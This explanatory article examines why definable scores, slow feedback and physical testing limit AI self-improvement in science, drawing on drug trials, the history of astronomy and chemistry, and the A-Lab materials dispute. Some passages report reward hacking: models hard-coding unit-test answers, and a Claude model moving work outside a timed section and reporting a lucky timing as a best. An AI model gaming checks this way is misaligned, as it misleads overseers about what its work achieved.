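# Success metrics, slow feedback and real-world testing as limits on AI self-improvement in science

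## What does an AI need from the world in order to improve itself?

An AI system improves itself when its own output helps make that system, or its successor, better. The idea is about as old as the field. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine smarter than its makers would set off an "intelligence explosion". Today, AI companies use their models to help write the code that trains the next models, and scientists use the same models to propose drugs, materials and experiments.

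AI progress has come fastest in code and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer almost at once. Much of science has no such check, because success may be hard to define, results may take years, and sometimes only a laboratory experiment or a trial in patients can test an answer. These difficulties might stop AI systems from improving themselves in drug discovery and other sciences, slow them, or only change how they improve. The effect depends on what self-improvement needs at each step.

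### The loop

An AI improves itself by repeating a basic cycle. It proposes something, such as a program, a proof or a molecule, and a test scores the proposal. The system then changes based on the score and proposes again. One full pass through the cycle is a round.

In principle, an AI could improve itself without testing its changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites part of itself only once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for a large language model, so working systems try a change, and a person or program has to judge the result. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could modify and test its own problem-solving rules. But according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), its success depended heavily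 on the human user, who interpreted the output and threw out rules that led nowhere.

### What changes between rounds

"The system changes" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together. Ren and colleagues describe an AI agent at time t as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Σ stands for the scaffold, meaning everything around the model: its standing instructions, its stored notes, its tools and the control logic that connects them. In slightly shortened notation, self-improvement is then an update:

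Aₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, E)

E is the evidence the agent generates by acting, such as test results, critiques or proposed edits to its own tools, and U is the rule that turns this evidence into a change in θ or Σ. Ren and colleagues count a change as self-improvement only if it outlasts the task. A model that reads an error message and corrects itself later in the same session does not qualify, because it has altered only its working state, which is lost when the task ends.

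Updating the weights is slow and expensive, but it changes the model's behaviour in general. Updating the scaffold is quicker and easier to undo, and its effects tend to stay closer to the situation that prompted it. It is still unclear whether notes and tools alone are enough. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at the AI company Anthropic, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that developers had so far explored only text-based memory for learning on the job, in which the model writes down what a user wants and reads it again later. He did not know whether this would be enough or whether the weights would have to change for each use.

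A third thing that can improve, even if the agent doesn't, is the candidate solution. Suppose a model proposes a recipe for a catalyst, a laboratory measures the yield, and the model adjusts the recipe. After twenty rounds the yield has doubled. If nobody retrains the model on the results and the model keeps no notes, it will be no better at designing the next catalyst. The exception is a solution that AI itself runs on. Faster training code starts out as a candidate solution, but once a company uses it to train the next model, it helps improve AI in a way that a catalyst or cancer drug does not.

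### Verifiable rewards

The usual way to change a model's weights in response to a score is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training shifts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some years the scores for language models came from people, who compared two answers and picked the one they preferred. Douglas told Patel that this brought the models closer to what people wanted but did not necessarily make them better at hard problems. People are poor judges of which answer is better; for example, they favour long ones.

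Douglas said that a cleaner signal worked, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and check that it returns the right values. A score that a reliable check of this kind computes automatically is called a verifiable reward. He attributed software engineering's lead over other fields partly to how easily a computer can verify code, by checking whether it compiles and passes the tests.

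A clean signal can still carry little information. Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns by predicting text and receives a correction at every word. In reinforcement learning, it may work through a long series of steps and get only a single number at the end, scoring the whole attempt. It also has to succeed sometimes, because otherwise it has no good attempts to move towards. A program that plays Go against itself avoids this problem because one side wins every game.

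Models can still cheat when a reward is verifiable, by raising the score without achieving what its designers meant it to measure, which is called reward hacking. Douglas described models that worked out what a unit test was checking and wrote the expected values straight into their code.

### A fast example

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a task that comes close to the ideal case. Anthropic gives each new version of its model, Claude, code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The score is the speed-up over the original code.

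Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, averaged 2.993x, according to its system card (the technical report Anthropic published with the model). An expert's reference solution reached 4x, which a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to match. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 16.53x, Opus 4.6 scored 34x and Mythos Preview scored 51.91x.

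Anthropic measured its own models, and no outside group has published a check of the figures. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left, so 52x does not mean that a company could train a real model 52 times faster. The comparison between models, which all started from the same code, is more informative than the multiple itself.

Within a trial, this task improves only the code that Claude is working on. The weights of Opus 4 did not change. The rise from 3x to 52x happened between models, through training that Anthropic's staff directed. The task is a small-scale version of the research that goes into building a model, and it would count as part of self-improvement only if the resulting techniques were used to train a successor.

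It is still a very good test of how quickly a system can propose, try and correct changes. Anyone can rank two versions of a program by elapsed time, and the correctness checks are meant to exclude programs that are fast because they skip the work. The model being trained is small, so each run is short enough for Claude to try many versions in a session. Each run also tests the actual program, whereas a simulated molecule only stands in for a real one.

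Even so, Mythos Preview got around the timing test in some trials. It found a function that ran outside the timed section and moved the real computation there, so the timed section only had to look up the answer. In a separate optimisation job, it ran about 160 further experiments after the real work was over, most of them on identical code, and recorded a lucky timing of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes put the stable median at about 7.58. Anthropic's automated checks flagged the timing trick, and the company left the affected trials out of the scores. Such checks are easy when the complete record of an experiment is a text file and anyone can run the code again. They would be much harder if every repeat required a new batch of cells or group of patients.

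### Three conditions that science often fails to meet

The training-code task is easy to learn from for reasons that have little to do with how clever the model is:

1. It has a definable score. Someone could write down in advance what counts as better, precisely enough for a program to rank two results.
2. It gives a prompt result. The score arrives soon enough to shape the next attempt, and the hundred after that.
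3. Its test needs no physical experiment. A computer produces the result without anyone having to mix, grow, build or dose anything.

These conditions often fail together, but each can fail on its own. Writing a great essay lacks only a definable score. A reader can finish the essay in ten minutes and no laboratory is involved, but there is no test to run. Douglas gave Patel this example of where reinforcement learning struggles. He thought science was better placed than literature, and guessed that an AI would help to win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because the scientific work contains more layers that someone can verify. Training a very large language model lacks only a quick result. The model's error in predicting text is an exact figure and everything happens inside computers, but the run can last for months. Mixing two solutions to reach a given acidity fails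 only because it requires a physical experiment. The meter shows a precise number within seconds, but a person or a robot has to pour the solutions.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one difficulty may do nothing for the others. Robots can take over the pouring in a laboratory, but they cannot make a slow disease progress faster. Anthropic concedes that no amount of intelligence can reveal early what a drug does over decades of use. This would be true even if machines carried out every step of the study. Quick results from an automated laboratory are also of little help to a researcher who cannot say which of two theories is more illuminating.

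People can sometimes supply a metric for research that seems hard to score. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share of the gap a method closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and Anthropic reports that the result did not carry over cleanly to models at production scale, so the score captured only part of what people cared about.

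An AI can also get feedback on physical experiments at software speed if somebody has already done the measuring. The gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics has a test in which participants receive a small set of laboratory measurements on RNA sequences and must predict how well other sequences will function. A program then compares the predictions with the known values. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, with a two-hour limit, scored above the 90th percentile of the 57 people who had taken the test since 2018, though below the best of them. Feedback on a sequence without a known value would be slower because it would require a new measurement.

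### The direct and the indirect route

An AI could become better at a science in two ways. The direct way is to learn from its own work in that science. For example, it proposes molecules, a laboratory tests them, and the measurements go into its weights or its notes. The indirect way is to become better at AI research, after which people apply the stronger model to chemistry or medicine. Anthropic expects the skills of automated AI research to carry over to the rest of science. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether these skills will carry over.

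The three conditions limit the two routes at different points. The direct route has to meet them in every round. If each test takes a month, ten successive rounds take at least ten months, however good the model is. The indirect route can go through thousands of rounds in code before any laboratory work begins, and it needs physical tests only when someone uses the finished model. How much delay it avoids then depends on how much the stronger model can do without trial and error. Toner and colleagues highlight two properties that affect this. One is sample efficiency, or how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and the other is the need for serial experimentation, where each experiment has to wait for the result of the last. A model that learned from a handful of examples and needed few successive experiments would get most of the benefit, while one that needed large amounts of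 new data from each field would still have to wait for laboratory results.

The indirect route is also limited, because not all AI research resembles the training-code task. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, examined Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, and Anthropic's system card for the model includes the findings. METR judged the model especially strong where the measure of success is clear and continuous and objective feedback is plentiful. Anthropic had by then stopped running its automated research tasks, which are scored quickly, on new models because recent ones had passed the highest human baselines on many of them. But METR also tentatively suspected that a good part of real AI research relies on sparser and more expensive feedback, and it found the model still below expert level in the judgement that such work requires.

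A shortage of computing power or research judgement could therefore stall the indirect route without affecting an AI-run chemistry laboratory. A shortage of laboratory capacity would stall the laboratory but not the indirect route. If the goal is a medicine, both routes still require human testing, because even a drug designed by a much stronger model has to be tried in people before anyone knows whether it works.

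### How a drug gets its score

A new drug passes through a series of stages, and each asks more of the compound than the one before.

| Stage | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Researchers choose a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that seems to play a part in the disease | Whether acting on this molecule could plausibly help |
| Hit | They screen many compounds against the target | Whether any compound affects the target at all |
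| Lead | Chemists modify the most promising hits | Whether a compound can be potent, selective and stable enough to serve as a medicine |
| Animal tests | Researchers give the compound to animals | Whether it is toxic, at what dose, and how the body handles it |
| Phase I | A small group of people, often healthy volunteers, takes the drug | Whether it is safe enough to continue, and at what doses |
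| Phase II | Up to a few hundred patients take it | Whether it shows signs of working, and which dose to carry forward |
| Phase III | Hundreds or thousands of patients take part, usually in a comparison with a placebo or the standard treatment | Whether it works on the trial's endpoint, the outcome that the trial sets out to measure, such as survival |
| Approval | A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, reviews the whole record | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks |

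An AI can take part in every stage of drug development, but the feedback it gets varies a great deal between stages. At the hit stage, a machine can measure how strongly thousands of compounds act on a protein in a dish, producing a clean number for each. Phase III trials measure the effect on patients, which was the goal from the beginning, but they take years and require a hospital system.

Roughly 10% of the drugs that enter human trials are eventually approved. This figure excludes compounds that failed earlier, during screening, lab work or animal testing, so the success rate from first idea to approval is much lower.

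Drug approvals give little feedback to a system that learns from scores. Ten runs of the training code give ten informative timings, while ten drugs that enter trials give one approval on average. If each drug has an independent 10% chance of approval, the probability that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In that case, an AI that learned only from approvals would have spent years and a very large sum of money without a single success to guide it. Failed trials do yield data on doses, side effects and how patients' bodies responded, and the earlier stages yield far more. But a failed trial often leaves open whether the target was wrong, the molecule was wrong or the dose was too low, and each of those calls for a different correction.

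## Can success in science be written down as a score?

Some scientific goals have an obvious score. A biochemist who wants bacteria to produce more of a protein can measure the yield of each batch and rank two batches the same day. Other goals have a clear score that takes much longer to measure. The designers of a drug trial can specify in advance how they will determine whether patients on the drug live longer, but the deaths they need to count may take years to occur. Developers meanwhile use earlier measurements, such as tumour shrinkage, which can mislead them. For some goals, nobody can yet say what the score should be. Physicists, for example, have no agreed formula for deciding which of two theories is better.

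Nobody today could write a program that scores theories by how much they explain in the long run. A survival trial can also be slow to produce a result, but its researchers fix in advance what they will count and when they will stop. With a new theory, nobody can list in advance the phenomena it will turn out to explain, and there is no date on which the counting ends.

### The argument from history

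Dwarkesh Patel, in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (2026), argues that AI can't be trained on big conceptual breakthroughs, because scientists recognise them far too late to adjust a model that proposed them. He thinks the history of science shows that when a major theory first appears, the available tests often fail to favour it, and some favour its rival. Recognition comes decades or centuries later, once the theory has proved more productive than the alternatives. Patel therefore disagrees with people who expect reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to work as well in science as it has in code and mathematics because an experiment seems to check a theory much as a unit test checks a program.

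The essay grew out of Patel's interview with Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing who also writes about how science works. Both draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A progressive programme predicts things nobody had thought to look for, while a regressive one needs repeated changes to accommodate results that don't fit. Patel claims it is almost impossible to tell in advance which kind a programme will be. His evidence is a set of historical cases, which can be tested by asking what an automatic scorer would have rewarded at the time.

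**Copernicus against Ptolemy.** Ptolemy's system put the Earth at the centre. It accounted for the uneven motion of the planets with epicycles, small circles that ride on larger ones, and with the equant, an off-centre point from which the motion looks uniform. In 1543 Copernicus put the Sun at the centre. He believed that heavenly motion had to be uniform and circular, so he dropped the equant and added more small circles to compensate. Patel says the resulting system was less accurate than Ptolemy's and no simpler.

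A program that scored the two systems on predicted planetary positions would therefore have ranked Ptolemy's higher, and so would one that penalised extra parts. Even if the systems were roughly level on both counts, neither program would have ranked Copernicus's higher. Another obvious test went against Copernicus. If the Earth circles the Sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody could see this shift, and the Greeks had already raised that objection against Aristarchus, who proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC. The stars are so far away that the shift is tiny, and Friedrich Bessel made the first successful measurement only in 1838.

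Copernicus's system did explain one thing better than Ptolemy's. The planets sometimes appear to move backwards, which follows naturally from watching them from a moving Earth, whereas Ptolemy had to build it in. Copernicus's system also implied that Venus would show phases like the Moon's, which Galileo observed in 1610. But the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed a compromise in which the Sun circled the Earth and the other planets circled the Sun. His system implied both things too. So a scorer in 1610 would have dropped Ptolemy, tied Copernicus with Brahe, and broken the tie in Brahe's favour because nobody had detected parallax.

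The wait was a little shorter than Patel's date of 1838 implies. In the 1720s James Bradley detected a different yearly shift in the positions of stars, which the Earth's motion explains. That was still almost two centuries after Copernicus published.

Astronomers proposed unknown planets to explain why Uranus and Mercury departed from the orbits predicted by Newton's theory of gravity. For Uranus, Urbain Le Verrier calculated the mass and orbit of a planet that could be pulling it off course, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly rotates, and it was turning 43 arcseconds per century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than the pull of the known planets could explain. Astronomers proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit and named it Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the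 discrepancy in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory.

A scorer that had learned from the discovery of Neptune would have rewarded the prediction of Vulcan, since the reasoning was the same. Failed searches for Vulcan would not have corrected the scorer quickly. As Patel points out, a committed Newtonian could say that the planet was too small to see, then that cosmic dust was hiding it, then that a magnetic field was disturbing the instruments. Each explanation was reasonable to check, and any of them would have been a triumph for Newton's theory if true.

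Nielsen adds a more recent case that ended the other way. In the 1990s, some people noticed that the Pioneer spacecraft were slightly off their predicted positions, which might have meant that general relativity was wrong. The accepted explanation is that the spacecraft gave off slightly more heat in one direction than in the other, which produced a tiny push. Nielsen says 99.9% of apparent exceptions have a dull cause like this, though the number is more a figure of speech than a measurement. If he is even roughly right, a scorer that always rewarded the dull explanation would nearly always be correct, but it would have missed general relativity.

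In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, as most of the measured ones seemed to be. Chlorine's was measured at 35.5. His followers suggested that the samples were impure, but no chemical reaction removed the supposed impurity. They then allowed fractions such as halves, which would fit 35.5, but closer measurement gave 35.46. A scorer that compared predicted with measured weights would have marked Prout's idea wrong, and better instruments would have made that score look more reliable.

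Almost a century after Prout, scientists found that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest close to 37, which averages to about 35.5. Chemists could not have separated them, because isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Prout had noticed something real, but his idea survived only because people stubbornly defended it against good evidence.

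Patel concludes that a scientific community has to back many programmes at once, and that a society of AI scientists would need individual systems with peculiar convictions that they pursue for decades. Nielsen agrees that keeping many programmes alive is valuable. Such a society could make breakthroughs without being able to score them, but it would use a lot of resources, since most of the stubborn systems would be wrong.

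The cases show that a sensible scorer can reject a good idea for a very long time. They don't show how often this happens, because Patel picked them for being misleading. A fair estimate would also have to include theories that won quickly on the evidence available at the time, and research programmes that people kept pursuing when they should have abandoned them.

### Could a model learn scientific judgement?

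Scientists accepted that the Earth moves before 1838, as Patel himself points out. Relativity is a clearer example. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and found none. Their result ruled out some theories of the ether but not all. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and held that objects shrink as they move through it. Einstein dropped the ether and changed the concepts of space and time instead. The two theories explained the known results about equally well.

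Nielsen regards measurements of muons made around 1940 as a severe problem for Lorentz's version. Muons are short-lived particles that cosmic rays create high in the atmosphere. They should decay before they reach the ground, but if time passes more slowly for fast-moving particles, as special relativity holds, many should survive the trip, and the numbers that arrive match its predictions. Physicists had sided with Einstein long before these measurements, so something other than a decisive experiment must have persuaded them. Perhaps a model could learn to respond to it too.

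This is a good reply to the claim that training has to wait for proof. If experts can recognise a promising theory thirty years before the decisive test, their judgement could serve as an earlier score, though a noisy one. Michelson, Lorentz and Henri Poincaré, among the best physicists of their time, never fully accepted the new view. When Patel called what the community did a "process", Nielsen objected to the word because there was no standard procedure that everyone followed.

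Patel raises the possibility of building good scientific taste into AI systems directly, if the same preferences work across fields and periods. Nielsen doubts that they do, because scientists already apply what worked before and so tend to get stuck where those methods fail. Newton is also a difficult example for anyone who hopes to copy a great scientist's taste. According to an essay by John Maynard Keynes that they discuss, Newton's unpublished writings on magic and theology show the same careful learning and accurate method as his physics, and he wrote most of them during the same 25 years.

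Alvin Djajadikerta notes in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that the AI systems now attempting whole research projects often grade their own ideas by simulated peer review and by agreement with established results. These are crude substitutes for scientific taste, since a proposal to replace the established results would do badly on both. A model trained on the judgements of past scientists might do better, but this would be hard to test. The model would already have read that Copernicus's theory prevailed, so his case couldn't test its judgement. A reliable test would need disputes that are still open, which may take decades to resolve.

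### How much of science is theory change?

Most scientific work, at least by volume, takes place within a framework that researchers have no reason to question, and many of its problems have clear answers. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed no new theory of biology, but Nielsen stresses that it did need about 180,000 protein structures, which experimenters had measured over decades at a cost of several billion dollars. A reader who replied to Patel's essay made the related point that some of the most valuable science is in biology, where experiments can be fairly quick.

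Given this reply, the argument largely does not apply to drug discovery. A chemist who wants a molecule to bind more tightly to a protein does not have to settle a dispute between theories like the one between Copernicus and Ptolemy, so such disputes are mostly not what slows AI down in that field.

A system may score very well within a framework that is wrong. In the mid-nineteenth century, the physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London fell as height above the Thames rose. He attributed this to foul air collecting in low places, but low-lying districts were in fact closer to contaminated river water. Djajadikerta argues that a model trained on Farr's records could have been useful for predicting which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit, but could not have discovered that a waterborne microbe caused the disease, because nobody had recorded anything about one.

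Besides this thought experiment, Djajadikerta cites a real experiment. Researchers trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits accurately using a patchwork of regularities, without forming any internal representation of gravity. The model had succeeded by the score it was trained on. Such a patchwork is good enough for many purposes, but nobody could use it to work out the tides.

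### Scoring simplicity

If good theories explain a lot with a little, then perhaps a computer can measure that. The minimum description length principle turns the idea into a formula. It favours the theory H that makes this sum as small as possible for the data D:

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the theory. L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to write down the data given the theory, which is small if the theory predicts the data well. An extra epicycle increases L(H), so it is worth adding only if it reduces L(D | H) by more.

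Programs can already search for simple theories in a limited way. AI Feynman looks for the simplest equation that fits a set of measurements. In a test on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, it recovered all 100, while earlier software found 71. Djajadikerta points out that such systems work on clean data, one dataset at a time, with variables that a person has already chosen, and that so far they have rediscovered known equations. A theory can also be simple and fit the known evidence but still be wrong. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, was simple and matched what physicists knew at the time, but it was soon proved wrong.

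The formula would not have favoured Copernicus's system in 1543. On Patel's account, the system had more parts than its rival and fitted the planets less well, so it scores worse on both terms. Nielsen finds Newton's theory compelling because one set of ideas covers the planets, the paths of thrown objects and the tides. In the formula, a single short H replaces a separate theory for each, which greatly improves the score. But this improvement appears only if somebody puts planets, cannonballs and tides into the same D, and in 1543 there was little reason to do so. Simplicity can be scored once the range of facts is settled, but part of Newton's discovery was that these facts belonged together.

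Patel and Nielsen also disagree about whether a machine could get from one theory to the next by simplifying the first. Nielsen suggests forcing a model to repeatedly simplify a complicated explanation until it is simple. Patel replies that this might reduce Ptolemy's epicycles but would not put the Sun at the center in place of the Earth, because that change at first makes the theory fit the observations less well. Another reader of the essay speculates that a powerful enough system could skip Copernicus and look for Newton's laws directly, in which case having to go through a worse-fitting theory was a human limitation. Nobody has shown a system doing this on a problem whose answer was not already known.

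A contradiction between two theories can reveal a problem without a new experiment or good taste. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity says that no influence travels faster than light. According to Nielsen, Einstein saw the conflict almost as soon as he had special relativity. A program could in principle check for contradictions like this one between theories. Finding one would be a useful signal that something had to change, although Einstein needed years of failed attempts to work out what.

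### When the score is clear and still wrong

A new inorganic material looks far easier to score than a new theory. In late 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Google DeepMind described A-Lab, a laboratory in which software chose recipes, robots carried them out and software interpreted the products (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*). The team said A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, a success rate of 71% (Chemistry World, 2024).

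The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. The team chose compounds listed there as theoretical, meaning they did not appear in the main catalogue of crystals that people had made. For each one, robots mixed powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the result and fired X-rays at it. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how their atoms are arranged.

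Szymanski and colleagues used a neural network to identify the compounds in each pattern. A second program then checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts the details of an assumed crystal structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The team had trained this program by reinforcement learning to minimize the difference between the two patterns. A-Lab counted a success if the target made up more than half of the sample, and otherwise tried another recipe.

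The score was numerical, quick and automatic, and it came from a real physical sample. The problems began because it measured whether the expected structure could account for the X-ray pattern, not whether the sample was a new material.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through 43 products, the original 41 plus two that the team had obtained with human help. They concluded that none of them was new. Among the 36 that counted as full successes, because the target supposedly made up more than half of the sample, they found at least one problem in 35:

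| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern matched the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team had fitted a different structure from the one it predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The most common problem involves how metals are arranged in a crystal. Two metals can occupy separate, regularly repeating positions, or they can be scattered at random over the same positions. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the standard calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom at a position. Many A-Lab targets were therefore ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form, and the two versions can have nearly the same X-ray pattern. Leeman and colleagues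 cite five lead-antimony compounds whose disordered versions chemists had described in the 1980s.

The critics blame A-Lab's procedure, which looked for evidence that the target was there but did not seriously test whether a known compound, or a mixture of them, would explain the X-ray pattern just as well. Their own analysis was limited too, because they had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they did not claim that their alternative fits were definitive.

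Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, had already answered the first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted further data in support of the results and conceded that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In January 2026 the team published a formal correction (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*), explaining that it had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". It removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. After checking the patterns by hand, the team confirmed 36 of the 40 and classed the other four as inconclusive, and outside reviewers assessed this work. These are not the same 36 compounds that the critics counted. The success rate is now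 63%, and "novel materials" in the paper's title has been changed to "inorganic materials".

The critics were right about novelty. Whether A-Lab made what it set out to make depends partly on the definition. The corrected paper counts a target as made if it forms in either an ordered or a partly disordered version, which avoids the most common objection but doesn't answer it. That definition is reasonable for a chemist who wants a robot to carry out a recipe, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the predicted ordered crystal can exist.

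A faulty score does more damage in a system that learns from its results. A-Lab kept a database of the reactions it had observed and used it to decide which recipes to try next and which to skip. If the software misidentified a product, the mistake could also affect the choice of later experiments. This could happen without reward hacking, because the score did not cover a question that an experienced chemist would have asked.

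The problem was not limited to one laboratory. In a November 2025 seminar, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt described prediction tools that still misclassify known disordered compounds as new ordered ones. One example was a tantalum-chromium oxide that Microsoft's MatterGen had proposed as new, but that turned out to be disordered when chemists made it.

This failure has a fairly clear remedy, unlike the problem of choosing between Copernicus and Ptolemy. Leeman and colleagues recommend testing every plausible known compound against the X-ray pattern, measuring which elements the sample contains, and using other techniques when X-rays cannot distinguish two structures. A program could do much of this. In its re-analysis, the A-Lab team compared the targets with known alternatives by hand, and the correction appeared more than two years after the 17-day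 experiment.

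## How slow is scientific feedback, and what does the delay cost?

A learning system can't learn from a score until it arrives, even if the score measures the right thing. A programmer can test a code change while still thinking about it, but a company that changes a drug molecule may wait years to find out whether patients do better, and must make many other decisions in the meantime.

### From a second to several years

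Stephen Malina complains in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* (2025) that biologists now accept slow work as normal. Malina leads machine-learning engineering at Dyno Therapeutics, the company whose RNA test Anthropic gave to Mythos Preview. He says a simple experiment, such as giving bacteria the gene for a glowing protein, takes a few days, and a more interesting one takes at least a week. He thinks it is nearly impossible to complete a full cycle with mice in under two to four weeks for less than $1,000.

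Part of the delay comes from preparation. Niko McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024) that copying a piece of DNA and getting it into cells takes up to a week, and that nearly every experiment in molecular biology needs this step. Human cells then divide only about once a day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that animal experiments take months or more and human ones often take years. The US Food and Drug Administration's public outline of drug development lists several months for Phase I trials, several months to two years for Phase II, and one to four years for Phase III.

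The table below converts these times into rounds of testing per decade, on the generous assumption that each test starts as soon as the last one ends. The times for a unit test and a small training run are approximate because both depend on the size of the program.

| Test | Time for one result | Rounds in ten years | Source for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | About a second | About 315 million | Round figure |
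| Small training run | About an hour | About 88,000 | Round figure |
| Simple experiment in bacteria | A few days | About 1,200, at three days each | Malina |
| Cell experiment that needs new DNA | A week or more | 520 at most | Malina; McCarty |
| Mouse study | Two to four weeks if quick, often months | 130 to 260 if quick, 40 at three months each | Malina; Amodei |
| Phase I trial | Several months | About 20, at six months each | FDA |
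| Phase II trial | Several months to two years | 5 to 20 | FDA |
| Phase III trial | One to four years | 2 to 10 | FDA |

An AI that learned from unit tests could collect more results in five minutes than from ten years of back-to-back mouse studies. The University of Toronto, which runs an automated laboratory for drug chemistry, says a successful drug takes more than a decade of research and development to reach approval. An AI that waited for approval before trying again would not complete one attempt in ten years.

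### What a late result costs

When feedback is slow, researchers complete fewer rounds of testing, so fewer improvements can build on earlier ones. In directed evolution, for example, a biologist makes many slightly different versions of a protein, measures them, keeps the best and mutates those again. Suppose each round makes the protein 10% more active. After a year of weekly rounds, it would be about 142 times as active as at the start (1.1⁵²). With one round every three months, it would be about 1.5 times as active (1.1⁴). Real gains shrink as the easy improvements run out, but a slow project may end long before that happens.

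A late result is also harder to interpret, because more has changed since the decision it was meant to test. Mithril Medicine, a company with one full-time employee, had this problem while developing antibodies for a rare muscular dystrophy. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to organise experiments at 11 outside laboratories. Anthropic bought the company in July 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic compra empresa de una sola persona que usó Claude* (2026), seven treated mice had about twice the grip strength of four untreated ones at six weeks of age.

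This result is hard to interpret because the researchers had assigned the treatment by litter instead of at random. They had also tested the treated mice 126 to 161 days after the untreated ones, and the colony had moved in between. The antibody may have made the mice stronger, but the litters may have already differed, or the move may have affected the measurements. The researchers acknowledge this in a technical report that has not been peer reviewed, and they call for a repeat that tests both groups at the same time, without the testers knowing which mice had the drug. By contrast, a software engineer comparing two versions of a program would run both within a minute, on the same machine.

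By the time a result arrives, the developer may also have replaced the model that made the decision. NDTV's *A One-Person Startup Just Got Bought By Anthropic* reports that Mithril went from an idea to promising mouse results in under 18 months, and that its first candidate could be ready for human trials in late 2028 at the earliest. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in eleven months. If a trial in 2029 showed that Claude had given bad advice in 2026, the finding would apply to a model Anthropic had probably stopped using years before.

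Such a result would still be useful, because a molecule's effect on patients doesn't depend on who or what proposed it, and any later model can train on the data. But it would be less useful for correcting the new model's judgement, since that model may no longer make its predecessor's mistake and may make new ones. This matters particularly for reinforcement learning, which works best when a model learns from its own recent attempts.

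### What parallel experiments can buy

A laboratory can make up for some of the delay by running many tests at once. In *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026), the biotechnology company Lila says it has designed, made and tested over 950,000 sequences of mRNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. One design was still producing as much protein on day 15 as a benchmark did on day 2, but Lila had to wait until day 15 to learn this, however many sequences it tested in parallel. Lila says another of its treatments took six months of work to reach a result in non-human primates.

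Companies often advertise how many tests they can run, but that number is a poor guide to how soon they can use the results. Absci's *Unlocking differentiated biology with generative AI* claims that the company's laboratory can assess millions of antibody designs a week. A full cycle of training a model on the data, generating new designs and testing them takes at least six weeks.

Running tests in parallel improves the odds of a success. At the usual 10% approval rate, ten independent drugs tried together have a 65% chance of producing at least one approval, in roughly the time one would take. It also helps with ambiguous results. Malina describes a cell culture that fails to grow, perhaps because someone prepared the growth medium badly or added an ingredient at the wrong time. Suppose there are eight possible causes and each test takes three days. Ruling them out one at a time could take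 seven rounds, or three weeks, while testing all eight at once in separate dishes could identify the cause in three days.

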